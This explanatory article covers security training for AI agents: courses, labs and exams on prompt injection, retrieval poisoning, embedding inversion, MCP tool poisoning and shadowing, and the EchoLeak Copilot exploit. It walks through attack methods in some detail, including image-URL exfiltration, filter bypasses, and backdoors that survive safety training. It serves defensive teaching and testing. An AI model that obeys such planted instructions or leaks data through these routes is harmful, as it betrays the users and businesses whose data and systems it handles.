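# Security training for AI agents: courses, labs and exams on retrieval poisoning, MCP attacks and agent exploitation

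## How AI agents work and where attacks enter

Security training for AI agents teaches people to attack agents with the owner's permission and to judge how well they resist attack. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that can call tools (search a database, send an email, run code) and act on the results. Since 2025, commercial trainers, volunteer projects and universities have built courses, practice systems and exams around such agents. Most of the attacks they teach exploit one property of language models, which is easiest to see by tracing a single request through an agent.

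### One request, step by step

In an invented example, a furniture shop gives its service staff an agent that can look up orders, search company documents, check a courier's tracking system and send email. An employee asks it to find out why an order is late and write to the customer.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) surveys open-source agents and derives a common model of how they run, which fits the shop's agent well enough. The program around the language model, called the runtime, waits for an event, which here is the employee's message but could also be an incoming email or a timer. The runtime then assembles the system prompt, an opening text that contains the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the session history and any relevant notes from long-term memory, such as a note that this customer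 dislikes phone calls. The employee's message follows the system prompt.

The runtime passes this list of messages to the model, which produces more text. If that text is a tool call, such as a request to look up the order, the runtime executes the call and appends the result to the list. Then the model runs again on the longer list. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit.

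The company's documents reach the model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. In advance, the software splits the documents into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. When the question about the late order arrives, the software converts it too and retrieves the passages with the closest embeddings. In its basic form, this search measures only similarity and does not check who wrote a passage.

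The courier's tracking system connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting models to outside tools and data. The courier runs an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools and supplies a name, a plain-language description and an input format for each. The shop's agent copies those descriptions into the model's input. The model uses the descriptions to write a call, and the agent's software sends the call to the server and receives the answer.

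By the time the agent writes to the customer, its input contains text from half a dozen sources, and outsiders can influence most of them.

| Part of the model's input | Who should write it | How an outsider can write there |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The developer | Seldom possible; an attacker must first alter the agent's configuration |
| User's message | The employee | Directly, if the shop opens the agent to the public |
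| Retrieved documents | The shop | By sending an email, invoice or review that the shop adds to its index |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's maker | By running, or taking over, the MCP server that supplies them |
| Tool results | The tool | By writing on a web page, delivery note or other record that the tool fetches |
| Stored memory | The agent | By any of these routes, if the agent saves what it has read |

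Three of these routes have names that recur in the courses. Retrieval poisoning means adding documents to a knowledge base so that they turn up in searches and change the model's answer or action. Tool poisoning hides instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads but the user rarely sees. Memory poisoning puts false facts or instructions in an agent's long-term memory, where they affect later sessions. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also covers attacks through the session history, in which one person's malicious message in a shared chat channel can change how the agent later treats the others there.

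### Why the model cannot tell data from instructions

All this text reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that inside the model there is no data and no instruction, "only ever 'next token'". The runtime labels the pieces, marking where the system instructions stop and where a tool result starts, and developers train models to give some pieces more weight than others. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and the model's tendency to follow them is learned and can fail.

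A developer can add a written safety rule telling the model to disregard instructions it finds in documents, but only the model applies that rule, and later text can override it. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular agents, including one whose developers had prioritized security, and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted data in a shared context.

Older software had a similar-looking problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and a careless program passes them to the database to execute. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* warns against expecting a similar fix for language models, which it calls "inherently confusable". It says some risk will remain whatever product a company buys,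 and the company has to manage that risk through how it designs and operates its systems.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's. MITRE distinguishes the variants by how the text arrives. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, guidance from a non-profit software-security foundation, gives the example of a message that gets a support chatbot to search private records and send emails. In indirect prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads, such as a document or an email. The Record describes a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that a recruitment system approves it. MITRE also lists triggered injection, in which planted text stays in the victim's systems until an event, such as an incoming email, causes the agent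 to process it.

Indirect prompt injection changes who counts as an attacker when assessing an agent. The user may be honest and careful. The attacker doesn't need an account with the business that runs the agent, and may have no contact with its systems except to send it a document.

### When a fooled agent can steal data

The harm an injection can do depends on what the agent can reach. If the agent can only summarise a page for one reader, the attacker can only corrupt that summary. To steal data, the attacker needs an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025.

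The shop's agent meets all three conditions. While looking into a delayed order, it could retrieve a stranger's email containing an instruction to collect other customers' addresses. It could then look up the addresses with the order tool and send them out with the email tool. Removing any one of the three conditions would prevent this particular theft. Without access to private data, the agent could not get the addresses. If it read only text from trusted authors, it would not see the stranger's instruction. If it had no way to send data outside the company, it could not leak the addresses.

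Data leaks are hard to block because an agent can leak data even without an email tool. MITRE describes how an attacker can get a model to include an image in its reply, with private data written into the image's web address. The user's chat window loads the image automatically, without a click, which sends the data to the attacker's server. To prevent this, the chat window should load images only from addresses the company has approved. For the email tool, the shop could use ordinary code to check that the recipient is the customer named on the order.

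The three conditions apply only to data theft. An agent that can delete files or pay invoices can do serious damage without sending any data out. The NCSC advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. Security people use the term "excessive agency" for an agent that has more tools, permissions or autonomy than its job requires.

### What an ordinary penetration test misses

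A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. On the shop's website, a tester would check whether anyone can log in without a password, whether one customer can open another's order by changing a number in the address, and whether the database executes commands typed into a form. CrowdStrike's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* lists the usual web concerns as injection flaws, authentication, access control and deserialisation (the unsafe loading of packaged data). An agent needs these checks as much as any other program. Pirch and colleagues count over 100 published vulnerabilities, five of them critical, in roughly the first six months of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent.

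Even if the shop passes every one of these checks, the stranger's email still works. The agent logs in with valid credentials, calls a tool it has permission to call, and sends a well-formed message. No single request breaks a rule, so a test of the access controls finds nothing wrong. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses real authority on behalf of the wrong person. To find the flaw, a tester has to plant text in one place and trace its effects to an action elsewhere, possibly in a later session if the text has passed through memory.

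A model can respond differently to the same attack on different runs, whereas a flaw in a web form can usually be exploited every time. Pirch and colleagues point out that the same skill (a set of add-on instructions that users install in an agent) can also produce different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text. A tester therefore learns little from one failed attempt and more from the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its defined goal.

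Cunningham and Dotter (2026) write in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that traditional security models remain essential but do not fully capture the attack paths that AI adds. OWASP had already told testers in its 2025 guidance to treat the model as an untrusted user. Pirch and colleagues reach the same position by comparing an agent with an operating system. In their comparison, the model corresponds to the user and the runtime to the kernel, the core program that decides what users may do. In the four agents they studied, the code that controls access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processes input, so an attacker who gains control of the input-processing code has already got past the file access controls.

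### The lists behind the courses

Courses on agent security mostly organise their material around three public references, two from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) and one from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation.

The older OWASP list is the Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP (2026) released the current edition on 3 August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the risks in order: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources), misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. Retrieval poisoning falls mainly under vector and embedding weaknesses. Hidden context exposure concerns the system prompt and tool descriptions. Developers should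 assume an attacker can discover both, so they should not store passwords in them.

According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote among practitioners accounts for three-quarters of the OWASP ranking, and 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases account for the rest. On the incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that companies fight injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom used injection or victims seldom recognised it. The ranking of excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, is better supported because the vote and the incidents agree on it. In OWASP's (2026) announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the list,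 advises security teams to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to put enforceable controls on what it can access and do.

That list treats the model as a component inside an application. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list for models that act, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026. The table follows the launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, with some wording from short definitions by Auth0, an identity-software company.

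| Entry | What goes wrong | Example in the launch post |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden text turns the agent to an attacker's purpose | EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act beyond its scope | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent loads a poisoned tool or component | GitHub MCP exploit |
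| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs commands that serve an attacker | AutoGPT, an early open-source agent |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | Planted data distorts later decisions | Google's Gemini |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges or intercepts messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | None |
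| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A persuasive explanation leads a person to approve harm | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its task or conceals what it does | Replit, a coding platform |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues present all ten as things early adopters have experienced. MITRE is more cautious in ATLAS, where it grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realised. It grades direct prompt injection as realised, but indirect injection, retrieval poisoning and memory poisoning only as demonstrated.

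ATLAS is much larger than either list. It groups attacks by tactic, which is the attacker's aim at a given stage, such as initial access, persistence or exfiltration (getting data out). Each tactic has techniques for achieving it, and ATLAS also includes case studies and countermeasures. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics, and EC-Council, a training company, put the totals that summer at 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. MITRE now publishes monthly releases, so a course's references to ATLAS can go out of date quickly. A student can use ATLAS to write up the theft from the furniture shop as a chain in which a planted email gives the attacker a foothold, the agent's own tools collect the data, and an outgoing message carries it away. The OWASP lists are better for checking that an assessment covers every broad category.

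### Forms of training

Training on this material comes in several forms, which providers often combine. A course explains attacks and controls in a set order, usually with exercises. A deliberately vulnerable lab is a practice system with known flaws, which students can lawfully attack as often as they like. In a capture the flag (CTF), players earn points for completing set attacks on such a system. OWASP's *FinBot CTF Is Live* introduces one that uses a simulated financial application run by several agents. An exam gives one candidate an unfamiliar target and a time limit, and sometimes requires a written report. Public competitions set many people against the same agents, often for prizes, and produce data about both the agents and the players. Passing an exam on an unseen target is much stronger evidence of skill than finishing a lab, because the candidate has to find the flaw, whereas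 a lab student can follow a published solution.

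## AI Red Team Academy: a lab on poisoning a document search system

AI Red Team Academy is a free, open-source course of eight modules, each with a practice lab. Its makers estimate that the whole course takes 60 to 80 hours. The labs run on the learner's computer in Docker, a program that keeps software in isolated packages. Learners need some Python and command-line experience and a basic grasp of machine learning.

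In the third lab, learners build a small RAG application and then attack it. The application stores its documents in ChromaDB, an open-source database for embeddings, and uses LangChain, a software library, to connect the database to a language model. Learners plant malicious documents that slip instructions to the model. They also reconstruct text from stored embeddings, work out whether a particular document is in the database, steer searches towards documents they should not reach, and leak data through the model's answers. Two of the nine tasks cover more ordinary flaws: a database that requires no password, and bugs in the connecting software.

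### From document to answer

AI Red Team Academy's module *RAG Exploitation & Vector Database Attacks* describes how the system processes a document. Software first extracts the text and splits it into chunks, commonly of 256 to 1,024 tokens. Neighbouring chunks overlap by about 20%, so that a sentence on a boundary appears whole in at least one of them. An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, usually of 384 to 3,072 numbers. The database stores the embedding with the chunk's text and details such as the filename and author.

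When a question arrives, the database scores its embedding against that of every stored chunk. A common measure is cosine similarity:

sim(q, t) = (q · t) / (‖q‖ ‖t‖)

Here q is the question's embedding and t is the chunk's. The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides by their lengths. A score near 1 means the two embeddings point in almost the same direction. The database returns the k chunks with the highest scores, where k is typically 5 or 10, and the model answers from those.

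Because k stays the same as the collection grows, an attacker only has to outrank the best few genuine chunks for one question, even among millions of documents.

### Two conditions for a successful poisoning

The academy bases its lesson on *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which explains what a planted text has to do for the attack to work. The attacker chooses a question Q and a false answer R, and can add a few texts to the collection but cannot read it or query the model.

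Call the genuine collection D and the planted texts Γ, and let E(Q; D ∪ Γ) stand for the k texts that the search returns from the two combined. A planted text P must then meet two conditions:

- **Retrieval:** P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ). The text ranks among the top k for the question.
- **Generation:** LLM(Q; P) = R. Given P as its only context, the model produces the attacker's answer.

These conditions can conflict. A text identical to the question would rank very high but would contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted text from two parts, one that resembles the question and one that states the false answer as fact. They scored the attack over M target questions:

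attack success rate = (1/M) Σ 1[LLM(Qᵢ; E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ]

The term in square brackets is 1 when the complete system gives the attacker's answer and 0 when it does not. A text can meet both conditions and still score 0, because the model may also receive genuine passages and base its answer on those instead.

In the main experiment, the researchers planted five texts for each question and set k to 5. Results on Natural Questions, a question set with 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, show why the attack needs both parts.

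| What the attacker plants | Share of planted texts retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| Both parts together | 96% | 97% |

The abstract's figure of 90% is a fair summary. Across three collections and eight models, the attack succeeded 88% to 99% of the time when the attacker did not know which search software the target used. The academy shortens this to five documents in a collection of millions, which makes the attack sound easier than it was. Those five documents target only one question, so an attacker with a hundred target questions would need 500.

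The test conditions also favoured the attacker somewhat. The questions had short factual answers, the models dated from 2023 or earlier, and the scoring program counted a success whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. When the researchers read GPT-4's replies themselves, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. The attack worked less often against an agent that could search several times before answering, succeeding 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three collections. The module leaves out this last result, which matters most for a course about agents.

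The module's own demonstrations also differ from *PoisonedRAG* by planting instructions rather than false facts. *PoisonedRAG* tested planted instructions for comparison, and they succeeded only 62% of the time on Natural Questions. The module also covers HijackRAG, a later attack that uses instructions, and reports success rates of 90% to 97%. Both kinds of poison can work, but they call for different defences. The academy's sample screening program looks for phrases typical of injected instructions, along with passwords and invisible characters, so it would miss a calmly worded paragraph giving the wrong returns policy.

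### What a filter changes

Suppose an employee of the furniture shop asks how long a customer has to return a sofa, and the search uses k = 3. Three genuine passages score 0.82, 0.79 and 0.77, but an attacker has planted three that score 0.85, 0.84 and 0.83. The planted passages take all three places, so the model never receives the real policy.

A provenance filter restricts the search to passages from approved sources. It leaves the scores alone and changes which passages may compete.

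| Search | What reaches the model |
|---|---|
| k = 3, no filter | Planted: 0.85, 0.84, 0.83 |
| k = 6, no filter | All six passages |
| k = 3, filter applied before ranking | Genuine: 0.82, 0.79, 0.77 |
| k = 3, filter applied after ranking | Nothing |
| k = 3, filter before ranking, but the attacker has taken over an approved source | Planted: 0.85, 0.84, 0.83 |

The fourth row shows an easy mistake, which is to discard unapproved passages only after picking the top three. In this case the software discards all three, so the model gets neither the false answer nor the true one and may guess.

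Raising k gives only limited protection. In the second row, the model has to choose between three true passages and three false ones, and an attacker can plant more. Zou and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often once k exceeded the number of planted texts, because genuine passages filled the remaining places.

An access filter checks whether the user may read a passage, not who wrote it. It would keep one customer's complaint out of another customer's search. The shop needs both filters because an access filter alone would not stop a stranger's email from misleading the employee who received it and is allowed to read it.

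Neither filter works if the attacker can write the labels it relies on. In one of the academy's examples, the planted document is labeled as the work of the IT security team. The software that takes in documents should therefore record the source from the account or connection that delivered the file, and ignore any source named in the file. The academy also recommends storing a cryptographic hash of each document (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text) and having an administrator sign the most trusted documents.

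### Getting private text out of the index

Poisoning puts text into the database. Several of the lab's other tasks take information out.

Embedding inversion reconstructs a text from its embedding. The module teaches that embeddings can reveal the text behind them, contrary to what some developers assume. It describes a method called ALGEN, in which an attacker first collects about 1,000 texts with their embeddings from the victim's system. The attacker uses these pairs to calculate a conversion between the victim's embeddings and those of a model the attacker controls. A second model, trained to turn embeddings back into sentences, then produces a likely original. The recovered text often includes names and other sensitive details, even where the wording is not exact.

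The academy uses a simpler loop for the classroom. A language model generates a guess at the text, the program embeds the guess and measures how close it is to the stolen embedding, and the model uses the score to generate another guess. The example includes a hint that the text comes from a database of staff pay, which narrows the search considerably.

Inversion matters most when embeddings leak without their text, for example through an outside embedding service. An intruder who gets into a typical database doesn't need inversion, because the text chunks are stored beside the embeddings. The academy cites a 2025 scan that found more than 3,000 such databases open to the internet without a password. The first control is therefore to require a login, keep the database off the public network, and protect embeddings as carefully as the documents they came from. Adding random noise to embeddings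 makes inversion harder but can also make searches less accurate.

Membership inference establishes whether a particular document is in the collection. That fact can be sensitive if the document is a medical record or disciplinary file. The attacker only needs to ask questions, because a system that holds the record tends to answer with names, figures and references, while one without it tends to give uncertain answers. The module's sample program scores each answer, adding points for specific details and subtracting them for expressions of doubt. The test is crude because models also produce false details that are specific, so a tester should first calibrate it on records known to be present or absent. To prevent the attack, the software should check the user's permissions before it searches and give the same reply whether a forbidden record exists or not.

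Data can leak between tenants when several client companies share one database. Similarity search ignores ownership, so one company's question can retrieve another's contract if the wording is close. The academy warns that one tenant could also plant a document that changes the answers another tenant receives. The software should take the tenant's identity from the login and apply it to every read and write, or keep each tenant's documents in a separate collection. The model should not choose which tenant's data it searches. A tester can check this separation by placing a distinctive, harmless record in one tenant's store and trying to retrieve it as another tenant.

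### Poisoned documents and poisoned training data

People often use "data poisoning" for two attacks that need different repairs. Retrieval poisoning leaves the model unchanged, so if the shop deletes the false returns policy from its index, the next answer will be right, unless a crawler fetches the same page again. In training-data poisoning, the model learns from the false material, and deleting the source afterwards does not undo what it learned.

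The academy teaches the second attack in its fifth module, *AI Supply Chain & Infrastructure Attacks*. The main example is a January 2025 study in Nature Medicine, in which researchers replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with false medical information. The resulting models were more likely to produce harmful medical text, yet matched clean models on standard medical tests. The module also covers backdoors, which change a model's behavior only when a chosen trigger appears in its input. In experiments Anthropic published in 2024, planted backdoors survived the usual safety training.

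The classroom versions use a much higher proportion of poisoned data. One exercise adds two poisoned examples to a training set of eight, so a fifth of the data is poisoned. This shows how poisoning works but not how hard it is to find one bad token in 100,000.

An assessor can trace retrieval poisoning to the planted text by checking a log of the passages the system retrieved for each answer. If the model itself was poisoned, there may be no such document to find, and the owner has to investigate where the model and its training data came from.

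### EchoLeak

Security courses often cite EchoLeak as the case that showed these attacks could work outside the laboratory. The company Aim Security found the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails and files to answer questions. It is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed how it worked.

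The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking business email that contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, its search retrieved the email along with internal material. Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential details into an image address, which leaked them as soon as the employee's program displayed the reply. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

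Microsoft had several safeguards, and the researchers got past each one. A filter for injected instructions missed the email because it read like a message to a person. Another filter removed links from Copilot's replies but didn't recognise one way of writing them. Finally, the chat window loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch pages from elsewhere on request, so the data left through that service. The furniture shop would use the same control, which protects data only if no approved address forwards requests to outsiders.

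Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. EchoLeak showed that the theft was possible in a widely used product, but Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

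The academy's third module teaches a different Copilot flaw, which the researcher Johann Rehberger reported in early 2024. In that case, too, an email made Copilot search for private data, but the victim had to click a link before the data left. *Trust No AI* (2024) dates Microsoft's fix to July 2024, while the academy dates it to August. EchoLeak shows that even careful users are at risk, which a learner who knows only the older case might not realize.

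Reddy and Gujral recommend marking outside content so that the model treats it as untrusted, and controlling access based on where content came from. Marking works only if the model follows the marks. Keeping external email out of searches for internal documents doesn't rely on marks, but it makes Copilot less useful to people whose work arrives by email.

### Newer attacks and defences

Later research suggests that poisoning is easier in some respects and harder in others. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack that needs only one planted text per question and outperformed earlier attacks in the paper's tests. In the sofa example, a single planted passage at 0.85 would leave two places for genuine ones, so the attack would work only if the model followed the one false passage over two true ones.

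Many real systems add a reranker, which *PoisonedRAG* did not test. After the first search, this second model reads each candidate passage alongside the question and keeps those that answer it best. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* that older attacks are much less effective against such systems. Splitting a planted document into chunks can separate the part that gets it retrieved from the part that carries the false answer. To measure this effect, the researchers divided the similarity score of the document's best chunk by that of the whole document. With the smallest chunks, the median ratio for *PoisonedRAG* was 0.32, well below the 0.70 a chunk needed to get past the reranker reliably.

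That result may not apply to every planted text. The false passages in Zou and colleagues' experiments were about 30 words long. If Nie and colleagues measured chunks in tokens, as is usual, such a passage would easily fit in one chunk. Nie and colleagues also designed an attack that makes each part of the document persuasive on its own, and its median was 0.81 at the same chunk size. Splitting and reranking can stop a careless attacker, but they are meant to improve search quality and are not a reliable security barrier.

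Several defences target the poisoned texts directly. Zou and colleagues found that rewording the question before the search reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%, and that removing duplicate texts made no difference. Nie and colleagues describe two newer designs, RobustRAG and TrustRAG. RobustRAG processes each retrieved passage separately and then combines the results, which limits the influence of any one bad passage. TrustRAG groups passages by their embeddings to find suspicious clusters, then resolves conflicts among the remaining passages. RobustRAG should help most against a single planted text, but it can do little in the sofa example, where all three passages are false.

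Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, tested poisoning against an AI security agent that looked for vulnerabilities and consulted a library of 8,651 write-ups by other security researchers. They planted a single false write-up, which took 30 to 60 minutes to compose. It might claim, for instance, that a hidden protection made a real flaw harmless. When the agent accepted the false claim, it abandoned the correct line of attack, and in a real assessment it could have reported a vulnerable system as safe.

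The agent accepted or rejected the write-up's claims depending on what it could check. It rejected claims that contradicted the source code it could see, and false claims about three famous flaws, including Log4Shell, that the model already had good knowledge of. It accepted false claims about seven of eight flaws published after the model's training data ended. Park and colleagues sort claims into three levels: those the agent can check in the code, those it can judge from the model's existing knowledge, and those that depend on how outside software behaves when it runs. They assigned the levels partly by looking at which claims the agent accepted, so the close match between level and outcome is weaker evidence than it looks.

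Park and colleagues also tried instructing the agent to separate claims it could verify from claims it could not. In five cases where the agent had always accepted the poisoned content, acceptance dropped to zero or nearly zero. The agent had source code to fall back on in those cases, but the instruction cannot provide evidence where there is none. Consulting several sources helped when a correct write-up was available, though an attacker could publish several false ones. They advise that an agent look for more evidence or ask a person when its plan depends on a single claim it cannot check.

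### What the lab simplifies

The academy's exercises make it too easy to get a planted document retrieved. In the module's main demonstration of injected instructions, the database holds two genuine documents and one planted one, and the search returns the top three, so the planted document reaches the model whatever it contains. A learner can run the demonstration successfully without learning how to make a planted document outrank genuine ones.

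The demonstration also has no reranker or access filter, and the person running it adds the planted document directly. In a real assessment, finding a way to get a document into the index can take most of the effort. Several other examples, including the one on membership inference, use prewritten replies in place of the assistant, so they illustrate a method without testing it.

In Lab 3, learners carry out each attack, but none of the nine tasks requires them to measure how often it works. The academy teaches attack success rates in its second lab, so learners who take the course in order could measure them here. The fourth module covers poisoned long-term memory, and the seventh covers automated testing tools.

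Parts of the course are also out of date. Its first module teaches the 2025 edition of OWASP's list and gives the number of techniques in MITRE ATLAS as 66, but ATLAS had about 170 by the summer of 2026.

An instructor could fix the lab's largest gap in an afternoon by loading a few thousand genuine documents into the database and letting learners add text only through an ordinary upload form. Learners would then run each attack twenty times with the provenance filter off and twenty times with it on. They would separately record how often the planted text was among the top k results, which tests the search and its filters, and how often the model gave the false answer, which tests how the model handles what it reads.

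## Damn Vulnerable MCP Server: ten exercises on attacking agent tools

Damn Vulnerable MCP Server is a free practice lab that teaches attacks on agent tools. One attack uses a tool's description, which an agent copies into the model's input when it connects to the tool. This gives the tool's maker a more direct way to reach the model than poisoning a document search, which requires getting a document into the index. Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, who publishes as harishsg993010, built the lab with the AI coding tools Cursor and Manus and introduces it in *Damn Vulnerable Model Context Protocol (DVMCP)*. The lab is named after Damn Vulnerable Web App, an older practice site with deliberate flaws.

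The lab has ten exercises: three easy, four medium and three hard. Each one is a small MCP server with planted secrets, which learners try to reach by connecting an agent to the server. Ganesan's *Challenges Guide* gives the flaw, the goal and some hints for each exercise. There is no score, and every exercise has a full solution available.

### How an agent finds and calls a tool

The current MCP specification dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three kinds of program: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user runs, such as the furniture shop's agent. It creates a separate client to communicate with each server, and the servers offer the tools. The host keeps the full conversation and controls what each server receives. A server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server.

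The shop's client sends the courier's server a `tools/list` request to get a list of its tools. The reply contains each tool's description and input schema, which defines the inputs the tool accepts (for parcel tracking, a parcel number). When the model calls the tracking tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the parcel number, and the server returns the result.

*Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends that hosts show users which tools the model can see, display a call's inputs before sending them and let a person refuse the call. These are recommendations, so a host can leave them out and still follow the standard.

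Authorisation is optional too. Servers that run on the user's own computer usually take their credentials from its settings. For servers reached over the web, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) uses OAuth, a common standard that lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and points the client to an authorisation server.
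2. The client opens that authorisation server in the user's browser, where the user approves a set of permissions, called scopes.
3. The browser returns a one-time code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client's request names the MCP server that will receive the token.
4. The client attaches the token to every request. The MCP server checks that the token was meant for it and covers the requested action.

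An MCP server must reject tokens intended for other services. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids it to pass on the token it received, so it must obtain a separate one if it needs data from another company's system. Without these rules, an attacker could use a token stolen from one service to access another.

All this establishes that the shop's agent may use the courier's server. It does not establish that the courier's tool description is honest.

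### Text that the model trusts

In the first exercise, a server stores users' notes. If someone requests notes for a user who doesn't exist, the server repeats the requested name in its error message. The learner enters instructions in place of a name. The model reads them in the error message, finds a hidden resource and reveals the passwords in it.

Ganesan's fix in *Challenge 1* is to accept only letters and digits in a username, which works because usernames have a strict format. A more serious flaw is that the server gives the passwords to any client that requests them. Once learners know where the passwords are, they can request them directly. Requiring permission to read the passwords would prevent the theft even if the injection worked.

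The sixth exercise covers indirect prompt injection. A document tool counts the words in an uploaded file and returns the count and the file's full text. The learner uploads a file containing instructions, and the model follows them and reveals the server's API keys (passwords that programs use). One fix in *Challenge 6* is to return only the word count, which works for a word counter but not for a tool that has to read documents. The other fix marks the text as external and deletes one familiar form of injected instruction, but an attacker could get past it with different wording. A stronger control is to keep the keys where the document tool's agent can't reach them.

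The published solution also blurs the difference between direct and indirect injection. Learners paste the malicious document into their own chat message, so the model first receives the instructions from its user, which makes the injection direct. To test indirect injection, an instructor should put the file on the server in advance and have the learner ask for a summary in a new session.

#### Tool poisoning

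The second exercise offers two tools for looking up company information. Both tools' descriptions contain hidden instructions to fetch a confidential file and present its contents as part of the normal answer. One tool's instructions apply on every use, and the other's apply only when the query contains a code phrase. The learner asks an ordinary question about employees and gets back plans for a product launch and an acquisition.

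The security company Invariant Labs described this attack in April 2025. In its example, which slyracoon23 (2025) summarises, a user asks an agent to add two numbers, and a malicious addition tool steals sensitive data while returning the sum. The exercise is less realistic because its confidential file sits on the same server as the poisoned tools, so anyone who controlled that server could read the file without involving a model. A real attacker would use a poisoned description to reach data held somewhere else.

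At the furniture shop, for instance, the courier's description could list the customer's order history as a required entry in a notes field for tracking. The agent would fetch the history with its own order tool and send it to the courier in a well-formed call. The employee would see a correct tracking result.

A poisoned tool can do harm even if the agent never calls it. *Jumping the line* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a test in which a poisoned tool's description told the model to add a step to every command it ran through other tools. The extra step let every account on the computer read and change the user's files. The clients and models tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction. Asking the user to approve each use of the poisoned tool would not have helped, because the agent never used it. The test covered products from early 2025 and does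 not show how often the attack works on current models.

The corrected code in *Challenge 2* is the same tool without the hidden instructions. Only the server's maker can make that change, and in a real attack the maker may be the attacker, so the shop needs its own controls. Before approving a tool, it can read the complete description, including any parts the normal display hides. Microsoft's *MCP03* suggests having a model look for hidden instructions during this review, although an attacker may be able to fool that model too. For the courier's tool, the shop could write ordinary code that sends only a parcel number. The order history would then stay in the shop even if the model followed the description.

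#### Tool shadowing

The fifth exercise covers tool shadowing, in which a malicious server interferes with a trusted server's tools. The simplest method is to give a malicious tool the same name as a trusted one, so that the agent calls the wrong tool. The exercise has a trusted calculator and a malicious one, but both run on a single server under different names. The learner asks for the malicious calculator by name, enters a special expression and receives the system's passwords. *Challenge 5* acknowledges that the names differ "for demonstration purposes". No tool is shadowed, so the exercise is in effect a second lesson in tool poisoning.

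To prevent name clashes, the host can add a prefix to each tool's name to identify its server. In Ganesan's sample code, each server chooses its own prefix, so a malicious server could choose the same prefix as the trusted server. The current specification warns against relying on the name a server gives itself. The host or its owner should assign the prefix.

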